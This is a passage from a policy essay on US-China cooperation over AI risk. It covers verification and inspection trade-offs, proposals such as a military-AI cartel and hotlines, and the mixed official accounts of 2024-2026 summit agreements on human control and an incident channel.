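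The worked example shows how narrow the space for a deal can be. An analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival is racing, and his government will hold back only if he puts the chance below one third. Inspectors visit and find nothing. His estimate falls below one third if the inspectors had more than a 25% chance of catching a rival that was racing. If his leaders instead think second place is permanent and will race if his estimate is above 10%, the inspectors need more than an 83% chance of catching it.

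If a rival thinks that any inspection able to catch more than 60% of violations would also expose it to sabotage, a government that accepts a 60% detection rate can make a deal with it, but a government that requires a higher rate can't. Leaders who most fear losing the race need the most intrusive inspections, but they are also the least likely to allow such inspections at home.

Better technology could make more confidence-building measures possible. A sealed meter inside each chip might report how much computing its owner had done without showing what it was for. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judges areas of joint research by whether they would advance dangerous capabilities, share sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, and finds verification methods among the more suitable for cooperation. But a Chinese laboratory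 would be unlikely to trust a meter made by an American company.

### The arms-control "dead zone" and a cartel

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the trade-off rules out arms control for AI as a whole. In their chapter of the Perry World House collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" where military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They argue that an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and planes, while one who examined a leading AI model closely enough to check compliance with a treaty might see its algorithms, training data and how the army used it.

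Confidence-building measures would make military uses of AI easier to recognize without restricting AI itself. Governments have made military and civilian uses of a technology easier to distinguish before, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles were deployed in much the same way. By the 1970s, the armed forces had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the space agencies kept their rockets above ground, so an observer could easily tell them apart.

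Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies to set rules for military AI. One country couldn't impose the rules alone, because AI has spread too widely, and they think two wouldn't be enough either. The members might require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or be developed on separate networks. They would audit one another's military systems and deny advanced military AI to countries that ignored the rules.

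Companies would join for ordinary business reasons. Certified wood sells for more, and some large retailers won't buy anything else. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Customs officers in 86 countries help diamond traders keep out stones that finance wars. An AI company that wanted military contracts would similarly have to meet the buyers' standard.

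The cartel is a reasonable way to tell a delivery drone from an attack drone, but it does much less to address worries about AGI. A watermark identifies openly military systems, while the model an American analyst fears most would probably come from a civilian company and carry no watermark. China would also have to join a cartel whose leading American members refuse to sell to Chinese customers.

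Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that their cartel works only if a secret lead would be short and not very valuable, and if reaching AGI first wouldn't let a state eliminate its rivals. They think these conditions will probably hold. But a government that disagreed would have strong reasons to cheat, and such governments are the most likely to start a race.

### Measures that need less trust

RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that AGI could make conflict more likely but could also give Washington and Beijing reasons to cooperate. RAND's advice on engagement with China is mostly about how to avoid accidentally helping Chinese AI developers. Besides the tests that could also serve as training, RAND points to research on how models work internally. This research aims to make AI safer, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which help developers with less computing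 power, including Chinese companies under export controls. A proposal reposted as Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) accepts that deeper cooperation may have to wait and recommends planning for it now to keep the option open.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments, separate from bargaining over chips or regulation. The experts would share research on testing and reducing AI risks, and would discuss red lines only after trust had improved. These meetings would resemble the navies' private meetings, which probably helped at least as much as the rules did.

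Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy needs no agreement. It draws on the nuclear rivalry, which stabilized when both superpowers made their forces hard to destroy in a first strike. The United States would make its AI industry similarly resilient and develop ways to counter new Chinese weapons that use AI. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to keep American leaders' options open however the race goes.

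Resilience makes second place easier to tolerate, gives a rival less to gain by attacking, and doesn't depend on Beijing's honesty. But Beijing could see a program to defeat Chinese AI weapons as aimed at defeating China itself. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller acknowledges that a state can't maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that might reassure a rival. He lists deliberately leaving American AI facilities open to attack as one possible form of reassurance, though Congress seems unlikely to fund that.

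He also advises the leading country not to oversell AGI as a decisive weapon while its rival is nervous about it, which would require almost no sacrifice. He admits that companies looking for investors have more influence over this than the American government does.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the US said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

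In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was sensible but easy to make, because there was no sign that either country planned to hand that decision to a computer. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise.

The next opening came in May 2026. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, by Hass and Chan, reports that before Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury officials said the presidents would discuss cooperation on security and on threats from non-state actors. These are the easiest subjects, since neither government wants terrorists to have an AI-designed virus. CNAS reports that the two leaders then told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

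Officials met again in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held talks in Geneva. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent had told an audience on September 8 that the United States couldn't pause AI development because China wouldn't. The Center wants the two governments to define what kind of threat would justify slowing down together, and to set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.

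The September summit produced the incident channel and the dialogue with two names. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence," but China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The disagreement did little harm, though it shows how far the two sides are from a shared glossary. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

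Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent gave four aims for the dialogue, listed in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and having the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents. Afterwards, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. "Minimum guardrails" may be only a reporter's summary. The official accounts were vaguer and differed from each other.

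| Subject | American account of Shenzhen | Chinese account of Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Bessent's television interview; no written statement by the next day | An official written summary |
| Cooperation on AI | A ban on autonomous "major military actions" | A general promise of more cooperation |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI should remain under human control |
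| Chips | New limits will stay | Not mentioned |

NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describe the Chinese summary, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua on Xi's remarks about human control. The evidence for the military promise is Bessent's own account, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the promise appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to Reuters, Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, of "major" operations only. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles might break the first version and would probably satisfy the second, so it is unclear what China promised.

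Kyle Chan thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, a week before Beijing warned of a technological iron curtain.

### Calls that nobody answers

Crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has a worse record than between Washington and Moscow. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001 and landed on Hainan island, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, said in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United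 States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

Some of this silence is bureaucratic, since a Chinese officer may not want to say anything before the party leadership has decided what happened. Beijing also uses silence as a protest. It has often cut off military talks to punish Washington, as it did after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and so has lost contact when a misunderstanding was most likely.

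Chinese officials also object to some safety measures in principle. They have compared rules for close encounters to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. In their view, American spy planes will keep coming if they can fly safely along China's coast. Li Shangfu, then defense minister, argued in 2023 that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and planes to stay away. Americans reply that the planes are in international airspace and will come anyway, so the rules only affect the risk that someone is killed.

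The same objection would apply more strongly to an AI notice. If China gave notice of every large training run, American officials could estimate its computing power, which they can no longer do reliably from chip sales, and the Commerce Department could see which of its chip controls were working. The weaker side usually has more to lose from openness, as Khrushchev saw in 1955. Beijing could reasonably ask for some relief from the controls in return, which Washington is currently unwilling to give.

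An incident channel is easier to accept because it reveals nothing until something goes wrong, but it needs staff who can judge a technical report and are allowed to answer it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow through, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process." American officials also change with each administration. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office and his party has just lost both houses of Congress.
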